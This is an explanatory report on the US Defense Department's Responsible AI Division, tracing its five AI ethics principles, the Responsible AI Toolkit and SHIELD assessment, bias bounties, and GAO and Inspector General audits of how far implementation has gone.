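# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division and the Defense Department's AI ethics principles

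## What is the Responsible AI Division, and where did its principles come from?

The Responsible AI Division is a small unit of the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The Division helps the armed services and defense agencies apply five ethical principles for artificial intelligence that Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted in February 2020. The principles require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Division is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy and adoption across the department. DoD renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but nearly all the rules and audits that concern the Division use the older name.

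*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the Division's job. CDAO officials told GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. This work is closer to quality assurance than to policing. In its 2022 plan for applying the principles (the Pathway), DoD reasoned that uncertainty and hesitancy slow adoption, so trustworthy systems will come into use sooner.

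Policy oversight formally belongs to the CDAO as a whole, though press coverage has tended to describe the Division as a watchdog. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, described it as an office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI and reported that it had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. The Division is one of three offices within the CDAO that GAO identified as having a significant role. Another, the Policy Branch, plans to write or adjust AI policy, and it runs "sandboxes", interagency exercises that compare particular uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. The third, the Capabilities and Development Branch, plans to collect lessons from across the department. The components, meaning the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies, are mostly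 responsible for carrying out the work, and they reported 378 uses of AI between them as of February 2026.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The team started with six members. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan directed it and Marine Corps Col. Drew Cukor led it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and their task was to bring deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, into operational use in military intelligence for the first time. They planned to deploy algorithms to a war zone by the end of the year, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

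DoD needed commercial help, and in September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for analyzing drone footage. Many Google employees objected when they learned of the work. In April 2018, about 4,000 signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end it, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Around a dozen employees resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on, according to Fortune (2018). Google then published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

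Maven continued despite the protest and remains one of DoD's main AI programs. But the protest showed the department that some of the engineers it depended on worked for companies that could stop working with it. Shanahan later complained of "grave misconceptions" about DoD's intentions and promised to hire an AI ethicist, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*.

### The Defense Innovation Board's study

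DoD's leadership asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers, to propose principles. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The study took 15 months and ended in October 2019, so it must have begun within weeks of Google's withdrawal. The timing suggests a connection, although the board's *AI Principles* gives a more general reason for the work: practical AI was often brittle, norms for its use had not yet formed, and a serious discussion should take place "long before there has been an incident".

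The Board collected almost 200 pages of public comments and heard from more than 100 experts. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included Turing Award winners, retired four-star generals, human rights attorneys and arms control activists. Participants in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise tested the draft principles against realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence about how AI might be used in war.

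Two of the Board's choices shaped what followed. First, it decided that the principles would supplement existing law and ethics, above all the law of war, which already requires commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Second, it distinguished AI from autonomy, since some autonomous weapons contain no AI and most military AI is not a weapon. The principles were therefore meant to cover both combat and non-combat systems, while Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomous weapons, stayed in place. The Board wrote that it did not intend to gloss over contentious issues or restrict the department's capabilities, and it did not include a list of forbidden uses.

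The model the Board had in mind was engineering. Civil and chemical engineers, it argued, developed an ethical culture by holding practitioners to standards of technical excellence, often after accidents. Its military example was the Navy's nuclear-powered fleet, which had accumulated more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident that harmed human health or marine life. (The Board added that it was not proposing to put AI into the nuclear enterprise.)

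Most of the Board's 12 recommendations therefore dealt with institutions and technical work. The Board wanted a senior steering committee reporting to the Deputy Secretary, better testing methods, benchmarks that compare AI with human performance, and research on making AI results reproducible. It also wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), DoD's new AI hub, to sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature technology in low-risk uses could move quickly while immature or more dangerous applications got closer scrutiny.

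The Board unveiled its proposal at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019, according to the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Esper adopted an edited version four months later.

### The five principles

In plain terms, the text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* commits the department to the following:

- Responsible: DoD personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
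- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how to operate it, and DoD uses methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: DoD designs AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

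The version Esper adopted is worded more firmly than the Board's, since it states what the department "will" do rather than describing goals that DoD "should" set itself, but its commitments are mostly looser.

On bias, the Board wanted DoD to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently cause harm to persons. The adopted principle calls for minimizing unintended bias, which accepts that some will remain, and omits the reference to harm. Both edits are defensible. No one can promise an AI system free of bias, and without the reference to harm the principle covers a wider range of errors, including a biased forecast of spare parts. But the Board's wording showed which kind of bias mattered most, and the final version gives program managers no such guidance. Both versions keep the word "unintended", presumably because some military systems are supposed to treat people differently. A targeting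 aid, for example, must distinguish soldiers from civilians to be useful and lawful.

The Board called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". DoD kept the ability to disengage or deactivate but dropped "human or automated", so the adopted text doesn't specify who or what switches the system off. It also dropped "escalatory", which referred to a specifically military danger, that an automated system might escalate a confrontation before any commander had decided to. Escalation still falls under "unintended behavior", but a tester working from the adopted text has less reason to look for it. Neither version guarantees that a human can switch the system off, since the Board's wording would have allowed a purely automatic shutoff.

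DoD also made a less noticeable change to the responsibility principle. The Board had proposed that human beings remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, but DoD removed "outcomes."

The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" was open to many interpretations and that the text contained little detail about the battlefield. Nextgov reported that officials at the February 24 launch briefing said DoD would not field AI that failed to meet the principles, but that they still had to work out who would be held responsible at each stage from software development to fielding. Shanahan wanted contracts to use "non-obligatory language" to ask companies how they would address the principles, and said he was not suggesting enforcement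 at the beginning.

### From JAIC to the CDAO

JAIC was responsible for coordinating implementation. DoD had created the center in June 2018, under its Chief Information Officer, to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and run its own large projects in fields such as predictive maintenance and disaster relief. Shanahan moved from Maven to become its first director. JAIC therefore both promoted AI and coordinated its ethics, and the Responsible AI Division has inherited this dual role.

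Shanahan chose Alka Patel, a lawyer already working for the center, to lead the ethics work, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020). MeriTalk reported that Shanahan said she had "the right blend of technical, policy, legal, and ethics experience". As head of AI ethics policy, Patel had to turn five sentences of principles into tasks that engineers, testers and contracting officers could carry out. She had no authority over most of these people, who worked for the services and agencies. Her first task was to bring together specialists from across the department to work on implementation. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memo that organized the work into six areas.

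DoD received similar advice from outside the department. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Work, the founder of Maven, was vice chair. One of its many recommendations was that each military service, and each department or agency critical to national security, have a full-time Responsible AI lead in its senior ranks. DoD took up the idea of designated leads. CDAO officials told GAO that having components designate or hire them was one of the first tasks completed under the Pathway.

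On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to succeed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). According to DefenseScoop, the new office also took in the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer, and the Advana and Maven programs. It reached full operating capability in June 2022, when the JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" office.

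That arrangement lasted until August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CDAO (2025) said the change would accelerate AI transformation across the department, and Feinberg wrote in his memo of tying research, engineering and operational deployment more closely together. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". Shanahan, by then retired, said the message to the force was "This isn't a priority."

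Critics of the CDAO's move can point to the precedent of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the same under secretary had "impeded" the unit's influence, and Congress later ordered its director to report straight to the Secretary. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the CDAO's move would add no review layers. Even so, the Division is now one level further from the Deputy Secretary, to whom the Defense Innovation Board had wanted its steering committee to report. That distance may matter because the Division works mainly by persuading organizations that other people run.

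### Who has led the work

The CDAO's first head was Craig Martell, a computer scientist from the ride-hailing company Lyft, who served from June 2022 to March 2024. At a conference in Baltimore in May 2023, he said he was "scared to death" of how people might use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He worried that readers trust these models too much because they write fluently and sound authoritative even when they are wrong. He did not want to ban them, and later led Task Force Lima, which studied where DoD could use generative AI effectively.

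Radha Plumb succeeded him in April 2024. Late that year her office replaced the task force with a cell to speed up the adoption of generative AI. Douglas Matty held the post from April to December 2025 and oversaw the first large contracts with the leading commercial AI developers. Cameron Stanley took over in January 2026, the month DoD issued a new strategy for accelerating AI, and he still runs the office under its new name.

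Diane Staheli followed Patel as Responsible AI lead and headed the Division in the CDAO's early period, as the Pathway got under way. Matthew Johnson came next and led the work on the toolkit for AI project teams that the office released in November 2023.

The Division's current leader is not publicly known. In September 2026 the CDAO website listed nine officials, from Stanley down to the directors of individual programs, and none had a Responsible AI title. On November 13, DoD announced that the CDAO would be called the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and said that existing programs would continue uninterrupted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). By late November the redesigned site named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. When Vincent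 (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, asked about the office's current structure and leadership, Pentagon spokespersons provided no updated information.

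## How are the principles turned into steps for an AI project?

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's May 2021 memo set out six areas of work, which DoD calls "tenets," and the Pathway of June 2022 split them into 64 tasks, or lines of effort. The main result for people who build and buy AI is the voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, a long set of questions and linked software that a team can work through as its project develops.

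### The six tenets and the Pathway

In Hicks's memo, Department of Defense (2021) defined the tenets roughly as follows:

- Governance: oversight and accountability within each component and across DoD, with clear policies and incentives to adopt Responsible AI.
- Warfighter trust: education and training, plus a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
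- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk throughout the development and purchase of an AI product.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI as part of the formal statements of what a system must do, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, approves.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies, and the promotion of international norms.
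- Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI.

Requirements validation may matter most in practice. Contractors build what the requirement specifies and testers check the product against it, so a program manager has little reason to spend money on reducing bias or improving traceability if the requirement doesn't call for it.

Hicks gave the planning to a new Responsible AI Working Council. Its members were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank from the military departments, the Joint Staff, the General Counsel's office, the Inspector General's office and a dozen or so other organizations. She gave these organizations 14 days to name their representatives and the council 150 days to finish the Pathway. It was due in late October 2021, and DoD released it eight months later.

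The finished document was 47 pages long and gave goals, lines of effort and estimated timelines for each tenet. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* described two of the tasks, both assigned to the components' Responsible AI leads. Within six months, the leads had to report any significant barriers to meeting the requirements, including problems with infrastructure, hardware and software. Within a year, they had to send the CDAO their best examples of AI use, the failures they had seen and their ways of reducing risk. An office can complete tasks like these by submitting a report, even if no AI system changes.

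According to CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the Responsible AI Division coordinates the lines of effort, while leads and teams in the components are responsible for them. The CDAO supplies policy, tools and training, and the components apply them to their own projects. DoD's Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy of November 2023 added a wider plan for adopting AI, with Responsible AI at the top of a "hierarchy of needs" and good data at its base.

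### How the Toolkit works

The Toolkit follows a project through seven stages, which the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists as intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. A team can join at any stage, though the CDAO recommends starting at the beginning. Small teams can filter the questions by role or by principle, or use a "lite" version with only the most critical questions.

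The central exercise is the SHIELD assessment. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* gives the six activities behind the acronym, and the fuller guide explains what each one requires:

- Set Foundations: the team finds the laws, policies and ethical rules that apply, and identifies possible harms and opportunities. It writes these up as "statements of concern", notes of a sentence or two that it tracks for the rest of the project.
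- Hone Operationalizations: the team chooses concrete ways to measure whether the system meets the principles and whether each concern is under control.
- Improve & Innovate: the team uses software tools and other measures to reduce the risks, and looks for improvements beyond the minimum.
- Evaluate Status: the team tests the system against the measures it chose.
- Log for Traceability: the team checks that its documentation is in order, shares its lessons and notes where it still lacks a good method.
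- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: the team watches for declining performance and for new technology that could improve the system.

A second resource, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), helps the team decide which risks need attention. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, explained that the SHIELD assessment starts with this risk process. The guide covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. It treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, so a rare but deadly error can rank above a common but trivial one. Where several AI systems interact, the risk also depends on how heavily each relies on the others. For example, a route planner that takes its map from an image classifier inherits the classifier's mistakes.

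For each risk, the team decides whether to avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it, and then estimates how much risk remains. The questions then direct the team to suitable software, such as programs that look for bias in a dataset. The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* contains about 70 tools, most of them open-source. The CDAO offers them as examples without endorsing them, and DoD staff must still get the usual approval before using any.

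The Toolkit also assigns roles for each item. One person does the work and another is accountable for it and gives final approval, while others support the work, offer advice or receive updates. This way, program managers don't have to answer technical questions that a data scientist or a lawyer should handle.

Some questions are labeled "gate", which means the team should deal with them before moving to the next stage. But the CDAO leaves many details to the team, including performance measures and pass marks, because the team knows its field best. That is sensible for a department whose AI ranges from payroll to missile defense. It also means that the people who want to field a system may set the standard it has to meet. The CDAO planned to add benchmarks for common uses in later versions, along with a tool for assigning responsibility for the gates.

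The Toolkit was a "minimum viable product" when it came out in November 2023, and the CDAO was still calling it that after DoD adopted the Department of War name in September 2025. The CDAO has since changed the title on the Toolkit's home page to the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit", which keeps the acronym. The page still refers to all five principles, but the new title names only reliability, and a reliable system can still do something it shouldn't.

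### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines

The Toolkit builds on guidelines and worksheets that the Defense Innovation Unit published in November 2021. The unit wrote them for its own prototype projects, where a contractor and a government program manager work through the worksheets' questions together.

The steps cover three phases. During planning, the two sides define the task, the measure of success and the existing method the AI has to beat. They also establish who owns the data, who the users are, who might be harmed and how to return to the old system if the new one fails. During development, they decide how to prevent manipulation of the data or the model, who will monitor performance, who may change the system and how outsiders could audit it. At deployment, they check that the task and data still match the original plan, test the system again and revisit the possible harms.

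The Toolkit is much broader than the unit's guidelines, with more stages, roles and kinds of risk, and any DoD project can use it. But the guidelines are short, and they reach the contractor early, when the design is still easy to change. The CDAO said it would develop an acquisition version of the Toolkit with standard contract language, which would help the Toolkit reach contractors earlier.

### An illustration: a target-recognition tool

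The following example applies the CDAO's questions to an imaginary tool that looks for mobile missile launchers in drone images and marks them for a human analyst. The numbers are also invented, and the links between the questions and the principles are mostly a matter of interpretation.

At intake, the team starts with the responsible principle. The CDAO asks the team to name a senior person who is accountable for the project's ethical, legal and safety risks, and to decide how much direct human control the tool needs. For this project, the team records that the tool may only suggest a target and that an analyst must confirm it. The reliable principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses, so the team also records that the tool is only for daytime images of open country from two types of camera.

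During ideation, the team writes statements of concern, such as "The tool may label a fuel truck as a launcher, and a tired analyst may accept the label." The team estimates how likely and how serious this is and proposes a remedy, such as showing the analyst the unmarked image first. The CDAO also asks about uses beyond the system's original purpose and about combining it with other components, which is especially important here because another office might later connect the tool to a weapon.

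The assessment stage is mostly about data, and the equitable and traceable principles both apply. The CDAO asks whether the team has undersampled some classes, whether the data match the place where the tool will be used, and whether human bias affected the labels. Suppose nearly all the civilian trucks in the training images come from one country. The tool may perform badly on trucks from another country, putting civilians there at risk. The team records the dataset's source, labeling and known gaps on a "data card" so that an investigator can later trace an error back to the data.

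The team must also decide which kind of error is worse. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a tool that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly marks 5 percent of the other vehicles will produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Only about 15 percent of its alerts will be right. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the false alarms but miss more launchers. The CDAO doesn't prescribe an answer, but it asks the team to consider the likely consequences and the people affected. At this point it also asks whether AI suits the task and whether a tool without AI could do the same job.

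Testing again serves the reliable principle. The CDAO asks about natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, changes in the data over time, human error and malicious use. The team might add haze to the images, paint a bus to resemble a launcher and try to poison the training data. For the governable principle, the CDAO's own example is object detection. It recommends tools that estimate how well a system can judge a particular case, for instance by detecting images unlike those in its training data. If the drone flies over snow for the first time, the tool should flag the result as uncertain.

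Before deployment, the team repeats the tests on the hardware that the analysts will use. The CDAO also asks the team to train the users, check that the training worked, and set up a way to report failures and find their causes. It also asks about protection for whistleblowers. Once the tool is in service, the team compares the analysts' corrections with the tool's alerts, retrains the model when its accuracy falls, and keeps the means to withdraw it. The team also plans for the tool's retirement.

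The person accountable for a task could stop the project by withholding approval, as could the commander or program manager who decides whether to continue. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* notes that an authorizing official must also grant an Authority to Operate, DoD's formal permission to run a system on its networks. That decision depends largely on cybersecurity, so a secure tool with a biased dataset might still be approved. If the tool became part of an autonomous weapon, the separate review under Directive 3000.09 could apply.

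The Toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own, and it gives the Responsible AI Division no veto. Johnson and Hanna described the Division's team as DoD's "primary technical advisor" on the subject. A project team breaks no rule by ignoring a gate, but it may have more trouble defending its choices in a later legal or security review.

### Testing and justified confidence

Jane Pinelis, the CDAO's first chief of AI assurance, oversaw both its testing division and the Responsible AI Division. In CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), she described her team's aim as "justified confidence" that AI systems meet their requirements and support missions through ethical action. This means people's trust in a system should match the evidence, since soldiers are in danger if they trust a faulty system and waste a good one if they distrust it.

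Pinelis argued that different people need different kinds and amounts of evidence, which an assurance framework lets testers provide. An operator might need to know when the system tends to fail, while a commander deciding whether to field it might want to compare its error rate with that of the current method. The CDAO warned that there would be no "magic" Responsible AI numbers to set requirements against. Programs would instead have to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument that they have reduced the risks, backed by several kinds of evidence.

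For the imaginary launcher tool, the case might claim that analysts can use it safely over open country in daylight. Laboratory tests would support the claim about accuracy, trials with analysts would support the claim about human review, and monitoring data would show whether both still held in service. The approach suits principles such as "appropriate judgment and care", which no single test could measure. But a team can assemble a persuasive case from only favorable evidence, so the approach depends heavily on whether someone independent reads the case critically.

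The CDAO also wanted to treat Responsible AI like performance, reliability and safety requirements, with testing from the first design choices until after fielding. It conceded that nobody can test every operating condition. It also wanted staff without much expertise to be able to draft a sound evaluation plan, so that scarce specialists would be free to review plans across many programs. In May 2024 the CDAO published more detailed testing and evaluation frameworks.

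### Bias bounties and red-teaming

The CDAO has also asked outsiders to look for faults. On January 29, 2024, it opened an AI bias bounty, a contest modeled on the "bug bounties" that pay hackers to report security flaws. Members of the public competed for $24,000 in prizes by trying to get biased answers from an open-source chatbot in situations relevant to DoD. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest with BiasBounty.AI for about a month. The CDAO presented it as the first of two such exercises.

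In a later pilot on military medicine, the CDAO worked with DoD's health agencies and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three large language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The testers reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the CDAO's announcement in January 2025.

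Exercises like these are good at finding problems that developers didn't anticipate. A nurse may notice that a fluent summary leaves out a drug allergy, which a software engineer might miss. The reports can also become test cases for later models.

These exercises can't show how often a model fails in normal use, because the participants were trying to make it fail. The 800 reports, about four per participant, describe potential vulnerabilities that haven't been confirmed, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. An exercise that found few or no faults wouldn't prove that a model was safe either, since the participants might have missed the worst ones. The public contest's findings also may not carry over to a military version of a chatbot, which may fail in different ways because its data, instructions and users are different.

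### Adapting the process to generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, doesn't fit well into a process built around a defined task. Task Force Lima, which Hicks set up in August 2023, collected possible uses from across DoD and studied their risks. By November 2023 it had collected more than 180, including debugging software, speeding up battle damage assessments and summarizing documents. Hicks said at the time that most commercial systems based on large language models weren't yet mature enough to comply with the AI Ethical Principles.

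The task force's successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, started in December 2024 as a partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit. It took over the task force's findings and began with about $100 million for pilots and related work. It planned to use AI for work ranging from command and control, intelligence and weapons testing to finance, healthcare and procurement.

The CDAO launched a generative AI version of the Toolkit on December 11, the same day it announced the cell. The new version was meant to help teams apply a DoD memo on guidelines and guardrails for generative AI. The original Toolkit already touched on the technology, for instance with a question about whether the human feedback that developers use to refine a model might have the same sampling and labeling problems as other data.

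The reliable principle requires AI systems to have well-defined uses, which is harder when a tool is general-purpose. A team that adapts a language model to summarize maintenance reports can define that use and test it. An office that gives a general chatbot to its entire staff can't list everything they will ask, so it has to rely more on user training, usage rules and monitoring.

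## How much of the plan has been carried out?

By April 2026, nearly four years after DoD published the Pathway, the department had completed 35 of the plan's 64 lines of effort. The count comes from CDAO records cited in GAO's report of October 14, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO's report is the fullest public account of the plan's progress, but some of the problems it describes are old. Since 2020, auditors have repeatedly found that DoD was late in assigning responsibilities and lacked a full list of its AI projects or of the people working on them.

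### The Inspector General's 2020 audit

The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, originally planned its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) to look for gaps in how DoD governed, protected and owned its AI. The auditors soon found that DoD had no department-wide framework to assess, so they examined how far JAIC had got in building one and whether the components were protecting their AI data. They asked 23 components for lists of AI projects, interviewed officials, and checked security at four components and two contractors.

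They concluded that JAIC had taken few steps toward a framework, and the center missed a March 2020 deadline for one. JAIC officials said they had concentrated on hiring permanent staff, starting their first large projects and adopting the ethical principles. The officials also said that their director had no formal authority to coordinate AI across the department until October 2019, 16 months after the center opened.

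DoD didn't have a standard definition of AI either, although Congress had required one by August 2019. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, but the project's own manager said it didn't count because it only followed predefined flight formations. Officials who don't think of a system as AI have no reason to apply the ethical principles to it.

Components and contractors did not consistently take basic security measures such as enforcing strong passwords, locking idle systems and scanning their networks for viruses. The auditors worried mainly about theft, but an intruder might also use these weaknesses to tamper with training data.

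DoD's Chief Information Officer, replying for JAIC, agreed to create a central repository of AI projects, review the portfolio regularly and write legal and privacy procedures. The auditors found his answers on a standard definition of AI and a security classification guide unclear. When they published their report, three of their 34 recommendations were closed, 23 had an agreed remedy and eight were unresolved.

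### What GAO and the Inspector General found next

Congress then asked GAO to assess DoD's plans for AI. In March 2022 GAO reported on nine strategies and plans, after interviewing officials and surveying the department. The plans did not fully describe the resources DoD would need or the risks of adopting AI, and DoD's inventory of AI projects left out classified work. DoD agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and has carried out six. One of the six led to a memo on common AI terms in September 2023, four years after Congress's deadline for a definition.

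The seventh recommendation, to define the roles of the services and other organizations that work together on AI, is still open. DoD planned to define them in a directive that would follow the CDAO's charter. It issued the charter in November 2024 but had not published the directive by August 2025, when it moved the CDAO within the hierarchy and ordered a revision of the charter.

A recommendation can be closed even if the system it concerned has been discontinued. One was for a roadmap for bringing users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. DoD supplied a roadmap, merged parts of the platform into another system and later stopped supporting the platform. GAO reasonably counted the recommendation as implemented because DoD had adopted alternatives.

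In June 2023 GAO found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. By May 2025 the CDAO had drafted a decision aid for the components, but it was still in internal review. A 2026 GAO study of 13 AI purchases at DoD and three other agencies found that the agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from them.

In December 2023, GAO reported, again at the request of Congress, that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. DoD had described the relevant work roles but had not made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel systems. It partially agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024, DoD set a target of September 2026 for entering the roles and March 2027 for assigning the remaining responsibilities, and said it needed more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025. It considered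 the recommendation to make DoD's workforce plans consistent partly addressed and the other two open.

The Inspector General then examined the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). After reviewing policies and interviewing officials, the evaluators found that the CDAO's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. More than 60 laws, directives and other documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that the CDAO had absorbed, including JAIC. The new drafts would have canceled or incorporated only six of those documents.

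The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations. It settled one by supplying an overdue plan for carrying out the 2023 adoption strategy. The other, to finish the charter and an accompanying instruction on AI, was still open when the evaluation came out.

### Finished tasks and empty posts

A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense authorization bill included a provision for GAO to review how DoD was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. The review took about two years, and GAO issued its report in October 2026.

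The count of 35 finished tasks measures administrative progress. It gives every task equal weight, so naming a Responsible AI lead in each component counts as much as a job that takes engineers years. A finished task also isn't evidence of a safer system. Better evidence would be lower error rates after a team used the Toolkit, or a list of projects that teams changed or stopped because of what they found. The 29 unfinished tasks don't show that any particular system is dangerous, since a component can test its AI well without help from the Pathway.

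Some of the finished work could improve systems if teams use it. A 2024 statement by the CDAO lists free testing software from its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program and guidelines for generative AI. But according to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Some of the most consequential military systems run there.

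The Responsible AI Division has few people to fix such problems. A 2023 memo authorized 10 positions, including an AI ethicist, but seven were still vacant in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring after its realignment.

Three people can't closely follow DoD's 378 reported uses of AI. CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Division was never supposed to examine every project, since the components do most of the work. But the components need someone to answer their questions, and officials in GAO's survey said more access to Responsible AI expertise would help them.

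### The Working Council's lapse

The components were also supposed to get help from one another through the Responsible AI Working Council, the forum that had planned the Pathway. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the CDAO launched the toolkit in December 2024, near the start of the gap, although it may have kept working on the toolkit afterward.

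Officials from four components told GAO that during those months they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny described two of the cases. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components' practices while setting up its governance structure. The Air Force may have had to solve problems that another service had already dealt with.

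The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting out its members' responsibilities or how often they should meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again. A charter would give members grounds to object if the CDAO stopped calling meetings, though it wouldn't guarantee that the meetings were useful.

### GAO's survey of 10 projects

GAO surveyed 10 Defense Department components between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one use of AI. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

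| Topic | Answers from the 10 components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements | 4 said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 said it would happen; 3 did not know |

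The components had made more progress on committees and guidance than on the projects themselves. All 10 had taken at least one step on governance, but four had no requirements that matched the tenets. This is a serious gap because contractors and testers follow requirements closely. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. She also said that some of the projects were in early stages, which may explain some of the missing requirements and undecided monitoring plans.

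Six offices said they had identified risks in using their systems, which is what the Toolkit asks teams to do. The four that had found none may be more worrying. Their systems may be harmless or too new to assess, but it's also possible that nobody had looked hard enough. An Air Force respondent also said that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, a team will find it hard to meet the traceable principle or judge the risks.

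GAO cautioned that the results don't represent the whole department. The ten projects are less than 3 percent of the reported total, and the answers are officials' own accounts of their work. The timing may also have made the results look worse, because the council was not meeting for most or all of the survey period. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects through March 2026, but the survey answers date from summer 2025.

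Even so, the results fit poorly with DoD's public claims. CDAO's 2022 fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* quotes Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, as saying of Responsible AI that "that's the only kind of AI that we do." In December 2025, CDAO was still promising on its *Responsible AI* web page that DoD does not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned with the ethical principles.

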